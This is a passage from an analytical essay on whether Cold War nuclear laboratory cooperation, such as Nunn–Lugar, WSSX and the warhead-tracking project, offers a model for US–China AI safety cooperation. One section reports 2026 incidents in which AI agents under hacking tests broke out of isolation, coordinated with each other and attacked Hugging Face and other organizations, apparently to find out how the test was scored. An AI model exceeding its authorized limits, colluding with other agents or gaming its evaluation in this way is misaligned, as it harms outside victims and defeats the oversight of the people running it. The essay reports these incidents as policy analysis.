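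The evidence also counts against the argument for a single counterpart. Los Alamos and Livermore were rivals, and so were their Russian equivalents. When Boris Vodolaga of VNIITF met Lindemuth in 1992, he asked whether the two American laboratories got on like two fists pounding together, and after some thought made the same gesture about VNIITF and VNIIEF. Each American laboratory and its Russian counterpart still built their own channel. Contact slowed after Washington put the work under one office. In 1994 the Kurchatov Institute could work with the Americans more easily than VNIIEF because it was outside Minatom's authority, and the navy program did well partly because it was managed separately.

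The laboratories had no shareholders, but their scientists could still be self-interested, and officials complained that they promoted their own laboratories' products. In both countries, the laboratories' freedom depended on senior officials who granted and protected it, not on the laboratories' legal form. American directors had discretionary money under their contracts, while Russian directors worked under a sympathetic minister and a weak state. Much of this freedom disappeared when those officials left.

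Talmadge's idea of balance is sensible but hard to apply in advance, because almost any failure can be blamed afterwards on officials or scientists having too much power. Bunn's version, "Top-down, bottom-up, but not middle-through", is more specific. Presidents and ministers could remove obstacles and scientists could find workable solutions, but mid-level officials had little reason to take risks. He adds that initiatives from below work best when the country is undergoing revolutionary change, when the task is small and not very sensitive, or when they have public backing from the highest level. A state-owned frontier AI program would be large, expensive and highly sensitive, and neither Washington nor Beijing is as weak as Moscow was in 1992, so only the third condition could be met.

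## How much depended on Soviet collapse and American money? The Nunn–Lugar program

Russia's weapons laboratories opened to Americans when the Russian government sometimes could not pay salaries for months. The United States had money to offer, and both governments feared that someone would steal or sell a Soviet weapon. The largest American response was the Nunn–Lugar program, which from 1991 paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet states. Two rich AI rivals would meet in very different circumstances, so how useful the 1990s are as a precedent depends partly on how much of the cooperation was due to Russia's poverty.

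### The law of December 1991

The coup attempt of August 1991 raised fears that Moscow would lose control of its arsenal. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which later ran the program for the Pentagon, puts that arsenal at 30,000 nuclear weapons and an estimated 40,000 tons of chemical weapons. According to CISAC, the Stanford security centre, Mikhailov came to Washington in November and asked for help keeping warheads safe and storing the uranium and plutonium from dismantled ones.

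Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar attached their plan to a bill about tanks and artillery in Europe, the *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991*. It became law on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved. Congress let the president move up to $400 million out of the existing defence budget to help destroy, transport and guard Soviet weapons.

As the donor, the United States set the terms. Before a country could receive help to destroy its weapons, the president had to certify that it was committed to investing substantially in the work, helping Americans verify the destruction, complying with arms control agreements and respecting human rights. The country also had to commit not to modernize its forces beyond "legitimate defense requirements", replace the weapons it destroyed or reuse material from old warheads in new ones. Where the president thought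 it appropriate, the recipient would also repay the cost in oil or other natural resources. Congress wanted the work to use American technology and technicians as far as feasible.

*Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992), a review by GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the Nunn–Lugar program had no shortage of funds that July. Officials were still negotiating with the Russians about what to do, and had not yet tied most of the $400 million to specific projects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (2001), the Defense Department then received between $300 million and $400 million a year until 1998, and $475 million in 2000. The Energy and State Departments took over budgets for their own parts of the work in 1997. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015) reports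 that by 2013 American agencies were spending about $1.65 billion a year on such programs, some of it outside the former Soviet Union.

### From agreement to contractor

Defense Department projects went through the slow sequence of agreements and contracts that Bunn describes, and the president had to tell Congress at least 15 days before committing the money. Contractors then supplied equipment or did the work. Early deliveries included accident-resistant containers for warheads, armoured blankets to stop terrorists' bullets, and rail cars that let officials monitor a shipment. The United States also helped build a storage facility for bomb material at Mayak.

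These steps did not prevent expensive mistakes. At Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, the program spent $100 million on a facility for old missile fuel, but Russia had already transferred the fuel to its space program. J.D. Crouch, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress this was a "major wake-up call for us all", according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group.

American money also bought less access than the donors wanted. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) reported that Russian restrictions had kept American agencies from helping to protect substantial portions of Russia's warheads and bomb material. Russian officials were mostly satisfied with the program, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), but some senior ones called it unacceptable and even humiliating that American specialists were seeing state secrets at military sites.

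### Missiles, submarines and three new nuclear states

The Pentagon kept a running count of what the program had eliminated. These are some of the final figures from DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also published:

| Item | Number around 1994 | Eliminated by 31 May 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 |
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 |
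| Silos for those missiles | 831 | 498 |
| Submarine-launched ballistic missiles | 936 | 695 |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 48 | 33 |
| Heavy bombers | 233 | 155 |
| Nuclear missiles carried by aircraft | 906 | 906 |

The warhead figure is easy to misread because it counts deactivated warheads, which no longer have missiles to carry them but may still exist. DTRA explains elsewhere that destroying the missiles deactivated "up to" 7,616 of their warheads. The other figures are more reliable because they refer to large objects that Americans could watch contractors cut up or blow up.

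The program's clearest success was outside Russia. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had the third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear arsenals on their territory. By the end of 1996 all their warheads had gone to Russia, and the program later helped destroy the missiles that remained. Money was only part of the bargain, because Ukraine also wanted security assurances and compensation for the uranium in its warheads. It received that compensation as fuel for its reactors.

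Nobody can say how many of these weapons would have remained without American help. Arms control agreements already required Moscow to eliminate many missiles and submarines, and others would have been retired as they aged. But dismantling a nuclear submarine is expensive, and a government that could not pay its scientists would probably have put it off. The strongest case for the program is that it sped up the work and let Americans observe it.

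### Paying weapons scientists for civilian work

To reduce the risk that weapons scientists would sell their knowledge, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began to fund civilian research by former weapons scientists in 1994. A similar centre in Ukraine followed a year later. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) describes how an American-funded project ran:

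1. Scientists wrote a proposal. Their own government approved it and certified that the senior members of the team had real weapons experience.
2. In Washington, officials and scientists checked whether the work was consistent with American policy, scientifically sound and peaceful. They rejected a rocket for launching several satellites because it could have launched several warheads.
3. The donor governments chose projects together, and the centre's staff agreed a detailed work plan with each team.
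4. The staff checked the team's financial report every quarter before they paid the scientists through personal bank accounts. At least once during a project they visited the institute and interviewed scientists in confidence.
5. Pentagon auditors inspected a sample of projects. They compared timesheets with payments, and sometimes brought technical experts to read the scientists' logbooks.

Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day. In 2000, three-quarters of the scientists on American projects worked 100 days or fewer, and almost half worked no more than 50. GAO saw this as a weakness, because nobody monitored what the scientists did for the rest of the year and their agreements did not bar them from designing Russian nuclear weapons. But a senior scientist's pay for 50 days was at least $1,000, roughly what an average worker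 earned in a year, so even part-time work could have removed much of the financial pressure to sell secrets.

Whether it prevented anyone from doing so is much harder to establish. By the end of 2000 American projects had employed about 9,700 senior scientists. GAO calculated that this could be 12 to 32 percent of all senior Soviet weapons scientists, since estimates of their number ranged from 30,000 to 75,000. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian defence ministry had never submitted a proposal. The State Department replied that, on anecdotal evidence, the donors together had reached about half of the senior scientists, and that tracking them outside the projects would be impractical.

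An earlier outside assessment, the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996), was more favourable. It concluded that the centre was contributing to international security by giving meaningful work to people who might otherwise design weapons or sell their expertise. That is a reasonable judgement about incentives, but it does not establish how many scientists would have gone abroad without the centre.

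The Energy Department's program for weapons scientists, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, has a weaker record. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined 97 of its projects, which had paid about 6,450 people. More than half had claimed no weapons experience, and 972 were born in 1970 or later, too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at ten institutes in Russia and Ukraine said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. The department claimed to have created 350 jobs at one Russian institute, but officials there could account for only 160, most of them part-time. By then the program was supporting institutes that might otherwise have shrunk, which was nearly the opposite of its purpose.

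### Buying the uranium

In October 1991 the American physicist Thomas Neff approached Mikhailov in the hallway of a Washington workshop. The NRDC, which had put seismic stations near the Soviet test site in 1986, had helped organize the workshop. Neff handed Mikhailov a two- or three-page proposal for the United States to buy uranium from dismantled Soviet warheads and use it in power stations.

The two governments made an agreement along these lines in 1993. Russian plants took weapons uranium, which is about 90 percent the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and mixed it with weaker uranium until that share fell below 5 percent, enough for a reactor but not for a bomb. In Columbia University's *Steve Fetter Oral History*, the interviewer Jeffrey Hughes, a former State Department official, says the plants had converted 500 metric tons of weapons uranium by 2013, enough for 20,000 or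 more bombs.

Russia sold goods under the purchase agreement, and American power companies received fuel. In 1998 the US government sold the American buyer, the United States Enrichment Corporation, to private investors, and deliveries continued for another 15 years. Both governments had to sign the agreement, but a private company could carry out the American side. A physicist outside government had proposed the idea to Mikhailov before either government adopted it. This looks more like an exchange between equals than any other arrangement of these years, although Russia's need for dollars helps to explain why it sold.

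### Who benefited from the money?

The most serious criticism was that American aid let Russia spend its own money on other military needs. The Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act* argued that the aid eased the Russian military's budget problems and freed money for modernization and the war in Chechnya. The Hudson Institute's *Why Should We Underwrite Russian Rearmament* later argued that "money is fungible" and that if the United States stopped paying to guard and dismantle Russian weapons, Moscow would have to pay for the work itself, which by then it could afford to do.

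This argument works only if Russia would otherwise have paid for the same work. In the early 1990s it probably could not have, so American money bought safety that Russia would have gone without. The argument became stronger as Russia recovered. The condition about "legitimate defense requirements" did little to answer it, because those words could cover almost any new missile.

Other critics asked how much of the money reached Russia. The Congressional Research Service cites a 1999 GAO finding that American laboratories had spent nearly half the funds of the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention program, and that Russian institutes had received about a third after Russian taxes and fees. The Energy Department responded by limiting the American laboratories to 35 percent of each project's funding and arranging tax-free payments to the scientists. For the dismantlement work, spending money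 in the United States was partly deliberate, since the 1991 law had called for the use of American technology. This probably also helped the program win support in Congress, but it gave Russians a reason to question whom the aid was meant to benefit.

Hecker rejects the view that the United States should have left Russia to deal with its own problems. His *Epilogue* to *Doomed to Cooperate* calls the situation in the Russian nuclear complex in the 1990s the most dangerous in nuclear history. Yet nobody stole or sold a weapon, little nuclear material went missing, and few experts took their knowledge abroad. He gives much of the credit to the nuclear specialists, whom he describes as "part of the first line of defense".

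The loyalty of Russian nuclear workers, which American money could not have created, may have mattered more than the money itself. The program took years to reach most sites and never reached some, so for a long time little except the staff's honesty protected large amounts of material. The Russians did not want to rely on honesty alone. At a planning meeting in Ekaterinburg in July 1993, a Russian specialist asked an American colleague what to do when people could no longer be trusted to obey the rules. Alarms and detectors helped loyal workers guard against a few disloyal ones.

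### Which conditions would hold between AI rivals?

Poverty clearly would not be a reason for China to cooperate. China can pay for its own AI safety work and would hardly let the US president certify its military budget and human rights record in return for help. Russia stopped accepting such terms once it no longer needed the money. The Moscow Times (2012) reported that Russian officials were by then arguing that their country should give aid rather than receive it. When Moscow declined to extend the Nunn–Lugar agreement that autumn, it offered an equal partnership instead. The offer may have been only a polite refusal, but Russia did object to being a recipient.

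Some kinds of contact did not depend on Soviet poverty. In 1988 the Soviet Union let Americans measure a nuclear explosion without receiving aid for it. But that was a single experiment. Allowing years of work inside dozens of secret sites was a much larger concession, and there is little reason to think Russia would have made it if it had been rich.

Something else could perhaps take the place of money, most obviously the advanced American chips that Chinese developers want and Washington restricts. That deal would be harder to make than the uranium purchase, because each delivery of uranium left Russia with less weapons material, whereas each shipment of chips would leave China with more capacity to build the systems that Washington fears.

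The second missing condition is a surplus. Russia had thousands of warheads it no longer needed, and could give them up without losing its ability to deter an attack. Neither AI rival has dangerous frontier models that it wants to destroy. Old models are the nearest thing to a surplus, but they are also the least dangerous, so jointly destroying them would achieve little.

Fear of theft partly carries over to AI, since the American and Chinese governments both have reason to keep a powerful model away from criminals and terrorists. In the 1990s, however, the Americans wanted Russian uranium only as reactor fuel, and the FSB suspected them of spying, not of planning to steal a bomb. American AI companies regard China as one of the most likely thieves, so a joint program to protect model weights would mean showing a suspected thief how the weights are secured.

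### Runaway AI agents and loose uranium

AI systems that exceed their authorized limits are a more plausible shared danger. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes further cases in badly configured tests from April onwards.

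This resembles the problem of unguarded uranium in that the owner intended no harm and the victims could have been anywhere. In the 1990s Washington wanted Russian officers to keep firm control of Russian warheads, even though they had been built to destroy American cities. Beijing likewise has an interest in OpenAI controlling its agents, as Washington does in Chinese developers controlling theirs.

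But AI systems, unlike uranium, may try to escape. They also become more capable with each generation, whereas a fence and a detector that work on nuclear material today will work just as well on the same material in ten years. An outsider could help guard a Russian storehouse without learning how the warheads inside worked, but helping to contain an AI agent may require knowledge of the model, its training and the tools that monitor it, which developers keep secret.

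The United States and China may also disagree about how serious the danger is. Washington and Moscow both knew that one stolen bomb could destroy a city. The incidents of 2026 did far less damage, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, so Chinese officials could regard the incidents as failures of American management. That view would be hard to maintain if a Chinese AI agent did the same thing, which is plausible because developers in the two countries use similar methods.

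An AI accident can be mistaken for a state attack, a danger that loose uranium did not pose. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had a week to decide whether the US government had ordered the attack. The two countries therefore have a strong reason to set up a fast and credible way to explain accidents, even if neither needs the other's money.

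State ownership could make that explanation more authoritative, but it might also delay it. The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl nuclear power station, and Moscow briefly denied the April 1986 accident before asking other countries for help. Russian weapons scientists later told their American colleagues that isolation had caused the disaster, because Soviet reactor designers and operators had never been able to learn from their peers abroad. The memory of Chernobyl was one reason they wanted to talk about warhead safety, and neither side needed the other's money to do that.

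## Can safety methods be shared without revealing secrets?

American and Russian weapons scientists who worked together on warhead safety risked revealing what each side most wanted to hide, because many safety devices are inside the warhead. An engineer who explains how a lock works may also have to explain how the weapon fires.

*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, draws on four American cases and 20 interviews to examine when a nuclear power will risk sharing safety technology with a rival. Ding argues that this depends on how complex the technology is. If the technology is simple, such as a coded lock, engineers who hear that it is possible and useful can design their own. Complex technology requires tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together and cannot fully write down. The helpers have to spend time with the recipients, answer their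 questions and discuss how the device fits the weapon, and any of those conversations could reveal a design secret. Ding therefore expects governments to share complex safety technology only where the specialists on both sides already have a record of technical contact.

| | Little earlier technical contact | Established technical contact |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple safety technology** | Sharing is feasible | Sharing is feasible |
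| **Complex safety technology** | Sharing is unlikely, even if both sides would benefit | Sharing is feasible |

In this table, the Soviet Union of the early 1960s belongs in the top left and Russia in the 1990s belongs in the bottom right. China, which asked for American warhead locks in the 1990s, and Pakistan after 2001 belong in the bottom left.

### Telling a rival about a lock

In 1962 the Kennedy administration began fitting coded locks, called permissive action links (PALs), to American weapons in Europe. It also wanted the Soviet Union to have something similar, since an unauthorized Soviet launch would have killed Americans. Between 1961 and 1963 it made the idea known through a conference and a December 1962 speech by John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel.

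*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* attributes this success to the obvious shared benefit and to the simplicity of early PALs, which Americans could explain without compromising weapons secrets. The paper says the Americans shared "basic designs", though a public speech can convey little more than the principle. Sharing only the principle also helped Moscow, because Soviet engineers could build their own lock and did not have to trust an American one. But Washington could not tell whether its advice had made any difference. The Soviet Union did develop coded locks, but it had its own reasons to keep tight control of its warheads and might have developed them anyway.

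### Working on warhead safety together

In the 1990s the two sides went much further, and one of their first projects shows how quickly a safety problem can touch on weapon design. Under the Nunn–Lugar program, Sandia developed a container to protect a pit, the core of a warhead, in transport accidents and long-term storage. To design it, the Americans needed to know something about the size of Russian pits and how much heat they gave off. Jerry Freedman of Sandia recalls these "delicate issues" in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023). Rady Ilkaev of VNIIEF, the main Russian contact, worked out which questions the project needed to answer and dismissed the others. The container also had to meet International Atomic Energy Agency criteria, so both sides had an outside standard to test it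 against.

Ilkaev says in the same discussion that he looked for work that would be useful to Russia "while not touching on sensitive research areas". The Americans were ahead in technical safety measures, and after Chernobyl most Russian weapons specialists wanted technology that would reduce the effects of human error. David Nokes of Sandia remembers that the Americans also chose safety and security partly to avoid problems with classified information.

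In early 1993, while Washington was still considering Ilkaev's proposal for talks on warhead safety, Sandia set up its own program, the Surety Technology Initiative. The money came from a $1 million account that a Sandia vice-president had taken out of the weapons budget. Workshops on accident-resistant containers, hazardous materials and explosives followed. The program produced a lot of contact for little money. By the end of September, the laboratories had 40 projects under way, worth $500,000 in all, and had dealt with several hundred Russian nuclear specialists.

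The governments then let the laboratories discuss sensitive but unclassified information. According to CISAC, American and Russian specialists held four symposia between October 1993 and March 1994, two in each country, while officials prepared for formal negotiations. The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange (WSSX) agreement followed in December 1994.

Under WSSX, American engineers helped their Russian colleagues develop TOBOS, a system for monitoring warheads. The two sides discussed how to build it but exchanged no computer code, so the system was Russian and its users did not have to check American software for hidden functions. Sandia and the Moscow institute VNIIA also refurbished a site in the south of the city where specialists from both countries could test equipment for monitoring stored weapons. The site opened in December 1999.

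Even without sharing code or drawings, an engineer can reveal sensitive information by saying what does not work, which is called negative guidance. If a visitor describes an approach and the host says it will fail, the visitor can infer that the host has tried or analysed it, and can work on something else. A host who suddenly changes the subject may reveal almost as much. This complicates safety work because a warning about a mistake is often the most useful thing one engineer can offer another.

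Toevs (2023), an American who also worked on a civilian jobs program in Sarov, describes how the Americans helped with a problem they had heard the Russians were having. They arranged to present a paper on DMSO, a solvent, late one day at a WSSX meeting. The next morning the Russians thanked them and said, "This is indeed a gift." The Americans had offered an answer without making anyone explain the problem in front of the meeting. But they had still given guidance, and the Russians could tell from the paper's subject that the Americans knew about the problem.

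### American software for Russian warheads

Ding counts the Nunn–Lugar program's assistance as low in complexity. That is fair for the program's fences and armoured blankets, but not for the computer system it supplied to track Russian warheads. A member of the Pentagon team describes the system in an account from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

Direct talks with the Russian defence ministry's 12th Main Directorate, which guards the warheads, began in April 1995. The Americans first supplied 50 kilometres of security fencing. The Russians transported and installed it themselves because they were not ready to tell Americans about the sites. The talks then turned to how the directorate tracked its weapons. Storage sites sent reports to headquarters by fax, and the directorate estimated that a full audit would take two to three weeks.

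The Americans demonstrated a computerized alternative in Moscow, using a dummy database built from unclassified historical information. The Russians were interested but worried that the software, made by the American company Oracle, might contain a hidden way for the West to track their warheads. After weeks of talks, Oracle let Russian experts read its code in a secure room at its California headquarters, where they could not bring electronic devices or even pen and paper. The Russians also worried about electronic eavesdropping. American export law prevented the Pentagon from sharing its classified standards for shielding a room, so it supplied the best commercial material available. The Russian ministry then X-rayed the hardware and reviewed the software itself.

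The system eventually covered about 40 sites and cost the United States about $115 million. The Russians kept the Americans out of the Moscow command centre once it was complete. Specialists from both countries discussed what the database should record and how to detect tampering, without needing to exchange serial numbers, passcodes or dismantlement schedules. The directorate later said it could audit the whole inventory within a couple of hours. This account comes from someone with reason to be proud of the project, and much of the evidence of success is from the Russian users, but the precautions it describes are specific and make sense.

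The project supports Ding's explanation of why contact matters. The American participant says the last extension, to storage bunkers at missile bases, would have been impossible without years of technical discussion. But most of that contact developed during the project, starting with work on fences. Rivals who have never worked together may therefore be able to build similar contact by starting with simple equipment.

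That last extension also raised a different concern: a better inventory, besides making weapons harder to lose, could make them easier to use. The Pentagon approved the extension only after extensive analysis to ensure that the system would not help Russia manage its deployed warheads.

### Pakistan

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States feared that extremists could obtain a Pakistani nuclear weapon. It gave Pakistan training and equipment to protect its arsenal, but did not share permissive action links (PALs). RAND considers the lack of earlier contact between specialists an obstacle to sharing them, as Ding's theory predicts. But it reports that American policymakers also worried that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could increase the overall risk.

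Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American locks would contain a secret switch that could disable Pakistan's weapons. The Russians had a similar fear about Oracle's software, but they could resolve it by reading the commercial code. To reassure Pakistan in the same way, Washington would have had to reveal technology from its own warheads.

### How much can four cases show?

Ding's theory fits all four cases, but the United States was the potential donor in each. American secrecy laws, laboratories and ideas about which countries were dangerous may explain part of the pattern. Britain, France or China might have made different choices.

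Complexity is also hard to judge independently of the outcome. A PAL counts as simple in the Soviet case and complex in the Pakistani one, partly because the locks had become more sophisticated and partly because the requests differed. The Soviet Union received an idea, which anyone could read about by 2001, while Pakistan would have needed help with an actual device. Complexity therefore depends on how much of a technology one country hands over, as well as on the technology itself. Researchers who don't rate complexity before looking at the outcome risk calling a technology complex because a government refused to share it.

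The most serious rival explanation is the Soviet collapse, which alone could account for Washington helping Russia and refusing China. By the time of WSSX, Russia was poor, no longer led a hostile alliance, and had a surplus of ageing warheads. None of this was true of China, so the two countries differed in much more than their contact with American laboratories.

Some direct evidence suggests that contact mattered. Paul White of Los Alamos had met Soviet specialists during the Geneva negotiations on the Joint Verification Experiment and took part in the laboratory directors' visits of 1992. Ilkaev and his colleagues made their proposal that December on the sidelines of another meeting, and might not have raised such a delicate subject with strangers. But they also had an urgent problem, and Ilkaev gives several reasons for the fast progress, including that both countries' top leaders had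 approved the work.

Ding explains convincingly why helping a rival with complex safety technology is risky. His claim that contact is what makes governments accept the risk is plausible, but with only four cases he cannot separate the effect of contact from that of the politics of the time. A cleaner test would need a case in which two stable, wealthy rivals had years of technical contact and had to decide whether to share a complex safety device. None of his cases fits that description, though such a case would be the most relevant to the United States and China.

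### Which AI safety work reveals least?

Bucknall, Siddiqui and their co-authors ask a similar question about AI. They consider how serious each of their four risks of cooperation, such as helping a rival catch up, would be in four areas of technical safety work.

| Area | Why it may be safe to share | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | They mostly confirm claims that a developer has already made | Inspectors could learn about the hardware and its security, or a partner could hide a flaw in the method |
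| Protocols and best practices | They write down what both sides already know | Governments or companies could shape a standard to suit themselves |
| Shared infrastructure, such as testing software or computers | General testing software need not reveal national secrets | A partner could use the computers to build dangerous systems, or tamper with the software |
| Evaluation methods | A test measures a model and does not directly improve it | Techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities can also make it more capable |

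Bucknall and colleagues favour the first two areas but do not want rivals to avoid the others altogether. Much depends on the subject, since a test of whether a model gives false or biased answers reveals less than a test of whether it can attack a computer network.

Their advice on protecting model weights follows the same approach as TOBOS. Developers have to keep their security measures confidential, but countries could agree on technical standards, as they have for cryptography, and each build its own system to meet them. Each side would learn what a secure system has to do without seeing how the other built theirs.

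These ratings are the judgements of a group of specialists, who did not test them on actual exchanges. The specialists also left the benefits of sharing for later research, although the benefits are connected to the risks. A protocol that records only common knowledge reveals no secrets because it contains nothing new, so a developer that lacks a safety technique would gain little from it.

### When a safer model is also a better one

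RAND is more cautious. Its commentary of January 2025, which would rather keep to nontechnical subjects with China, gives three ways in which safety research can help a rival build more capable systems:

- **The method may do both jobs.** A developer can use reinforcement learning from human feedback to instil democratic values or Communist Party ideology.
- **A rival may put it to another use.** A test of how well a model conducts cyberattacks can also help train it to conduct them.
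- **It may lead to a new idea.** Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, is mainly meant to show whether a model is safe. In a few cases it has also inspired more efficient designs, which particularly help developers who cannot get the best chips.

Even a safety method that adds no capability could make AI more dangerous if it gives an army the confidence to use AI in weapons. RAND compares this to a driver who goes faster because the car has seatbelts and good brakes. American officials had the same fear about Pakistan, because warhead safety was never completely separate from military strength.

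RAND accepts that China's researchers will probably discover most of these methods themselves, but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. This is a reasonable argument for protecting recent discoveries, but it does not justify much secrecy about methods that Chinese laboratories already use.

RAND also argues that talking now could build the relationships needed for closer cooperation later, and cites PALs as evidence that earlier engagement helped. PALs are a poor example, because American and Soviet weapons scientists had hardly any contact in the early 1960s. WSSX is a better example, but the people who built trust before it were engineers working on containers and explosives. Officials who compare risk management frameworks would get to know each other, which is useful but would not necessarily make a laboratory more willing to discuss its models.

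RAND's preferred subjects may still be worth discussing for their own sake. For example, all three Chinese AI regulations that existed when RAND wrote required some form of incident reporting, so American officials could learn from China about it.

### Three examples, from least to most revealing

A published method for evaluating a model is the closest equivalent to the PAL speech. Britain's AI safety institute and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation have both released testing software, and institutes from several countries used it in a joint trial. A Chinese laboratory can learn from the software without meeting anyone. The risk begins when specialists discuss how to get the highest score. Bucknall and colleagues mention the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved models' performance on many tasks and later became part of some products. Rivals could therefore agree on what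 to measure and how to report it, while keeping secret their best techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. They would have to decide separately whether to share the results, which reveal what a particular model can do.

An incident report usually reveals more than a safety method does, because it concerns a real system. But it could give only the time, the harm, the affected computers and whether the developer has stopped the problem. A rival government would need little else to tell an accident from an attack. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face break-in the month after it happened, so a developer can describe a serious failure without giving away the model.

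Helping others prevent a similar failure takes more detail, and that detail is negative guidance. From a report that agents got through a certain kind of barrier, other developers can learn not to rely on it, but attackers can also learn where to look. The report also suggests how capable the agents were. The two countries could agree in advance on what counts as an incident and which facts to report, as Bucknall and colleagues propose, and leave the technical causes for a smaller group or for a later date, when the developer would have had time to repair the weakness.

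A safeguard built into a model's training is the most revealing of the three. Suppose an American developer had found a way to train AI agents to stay within their authorized limits, and a Chinese developer wanted to use it. The general idea might fit in a published paper. But to make it work on another model, the Chinese team would probably want to know about the training examples, how and at what stage the developer rewarded good behaviour, and what had gone wrong in earlier attempts. This is the kind of tacit knowledge Ding describes. Much of it would also help the team train a more useful model.

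TOBOS suggests a middle course. The American developer could explain which behaviour the safeguard should prevent and offer a test for it, then leave the Chinese developer to find its own training method. This would protect the most valuable knowledge, and China would not have to trust an American safeguard. It would also be slower, and might fail if the training method were the difficult part. Engineers can design a lock once they know what it must do, but nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent dependable from a description of the required behaviour alone.

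### Would a government owner change what is safe to share?

Sharing a safety method reveals just as much no matter who owns the laboratory, but ownership affects who can approve the exchange and who bears the loss if it goes wrong.

The warhead inventory is some evidence that state ownership does not always make safety methods easier to share. Oracle, a private company, let Russian officers read its source code, but the Pentagon could not legally share its own shielding standards. Commercial technology was easier to use because it was not classified, and the Russians could examine it without learning how the United States protected its secrets.

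An AI company would have more to lose than Oracle did. The Russian experts who could check Oracle's database code for hidden functions were not building a competing database, and they could not take notes. A rival AI developer could learn a great deal from reading a company's training code, even without notes. A government that owned the AI program could order it to accept that commercial loss, but would also be more likely to regard the code as a military secret and might not let anyone read it.

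The state laboratories had people who understood both the science and the limits on disclosure. Lev Ryabev, the former deputy minister, vetted projects for the science centre in Moscow and says he could tell "immediately" which ones were possible. AI has few people with that experience. Bucknall and colleagues point out that existing rules for universities and companies mainly concern a partner's identity and military links, or whether an item is on an export control list. They say these rules offer little help in judging what a particular safety technique would reveal. A government could train specialists to make that judgement and advise private developers, without owning the developers.

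## Can a channel survive spying charges and political rupture?

Agreed limits on what scientists may share do little to protect a channel once politicians believe that secrets have leaked through it. Formal cooperation between the American and Chinese weapons laboratories broke down for this reason in 1999, after less than five years. The American and Russian laboratories kept working together for more than a decade after that, then lost nearly all of their cooperation without any spying scandal.

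Hecker's history, published in July 2026, is the fullest account of the Chinese program, but he is an interested party. He directed Los Alamos until 1997, proposed the program and later tried to revive it, and many of the spying charges concerned Los Alamos during his years as director. Prindle's *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998) is a useful check on his account. Prindle managed Sandia's China projects, so she was also an insider, but she wrote before the accusations became public and had no need to answer them.

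### The visits of 1994

China's weapons scientists had wanted help with warhead safety for years. When Harold Agnew, the former director of Los Alamos, visited the Lop Nur test site in 1982, his hosts asked for PALs, the coded locks used on American warheads. Agnew took the request to Washington, but Energy Department officials said the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted. Twelve years later, the United States worked with Russia on warhead safety under the same treaty. Ding attributes the refusal of another Chinese request, in the 1990s, to the lack of earlier technical contact. By 1994 Los Alamos thought that China might have got help with its locks from Russia instead.

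Yang Fujia, the physicist who had arranged Agnew's trip, kept the contact going. In June 1990 he brought five Americans to Lop Nur. The Chinese knew that only two of them were full-fledged weapons scientists. The other three had links to American intelligence analysis. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), what American visitors learned about the geology and depth of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate Chinese yields more precisely. Both countries used these visits to collect information, although the later scandal concerned only what China had learned.

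In February 1994 Yang visited the three American weapons laboratories with General Qian Shaojun and Hu Side. Qian represented COSTIND, the military commission that oversaw China's weapons program. Hu would soon head the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's warheads. They asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for the American visit to Lop Nur, but the Energy Department refused.

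Hecker made his first trip to China a month later and found almost no nuclear security at a civilian institute in Beijing. He and his colleagues also suspected that Chinese warheads lacked one-point safety, a design feature that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive accidentally goes off at a single point. China seemed to rely on strict handling rules instead. Hecker made the case for cooperation to Charles Curtis, the under-secretary of energy who had just approved the security work in Russia.

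That May, Yang faxed Hecker some advice. If Hecker came as a scientist, he could arrange matters directly with Hu, but if he came as an official, he would have to go through COSTIND. Yang added, "no mixing." When Hecker visited the academy's main site at Mianyang, in Sichuan, in October, he found that it did work this way. Hu could approve foreign visits and joint work with outside institutions on his own signature, as long as no foreign officials took part. A laboratory under military control thus had more formal freedom to meet foreigners than Los Alamos, whose scientists needed permission from Washington.

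The Chinese were candid with their visitors, but not about everything. On 7 October, while Hu was entertaining the Americans in Mianyang, his academy tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur. Hecker did not know at the time. The Harvard researcher Hui Zhang has since concluded that the test demonstrated key principles for a more advanced generation of warheads.

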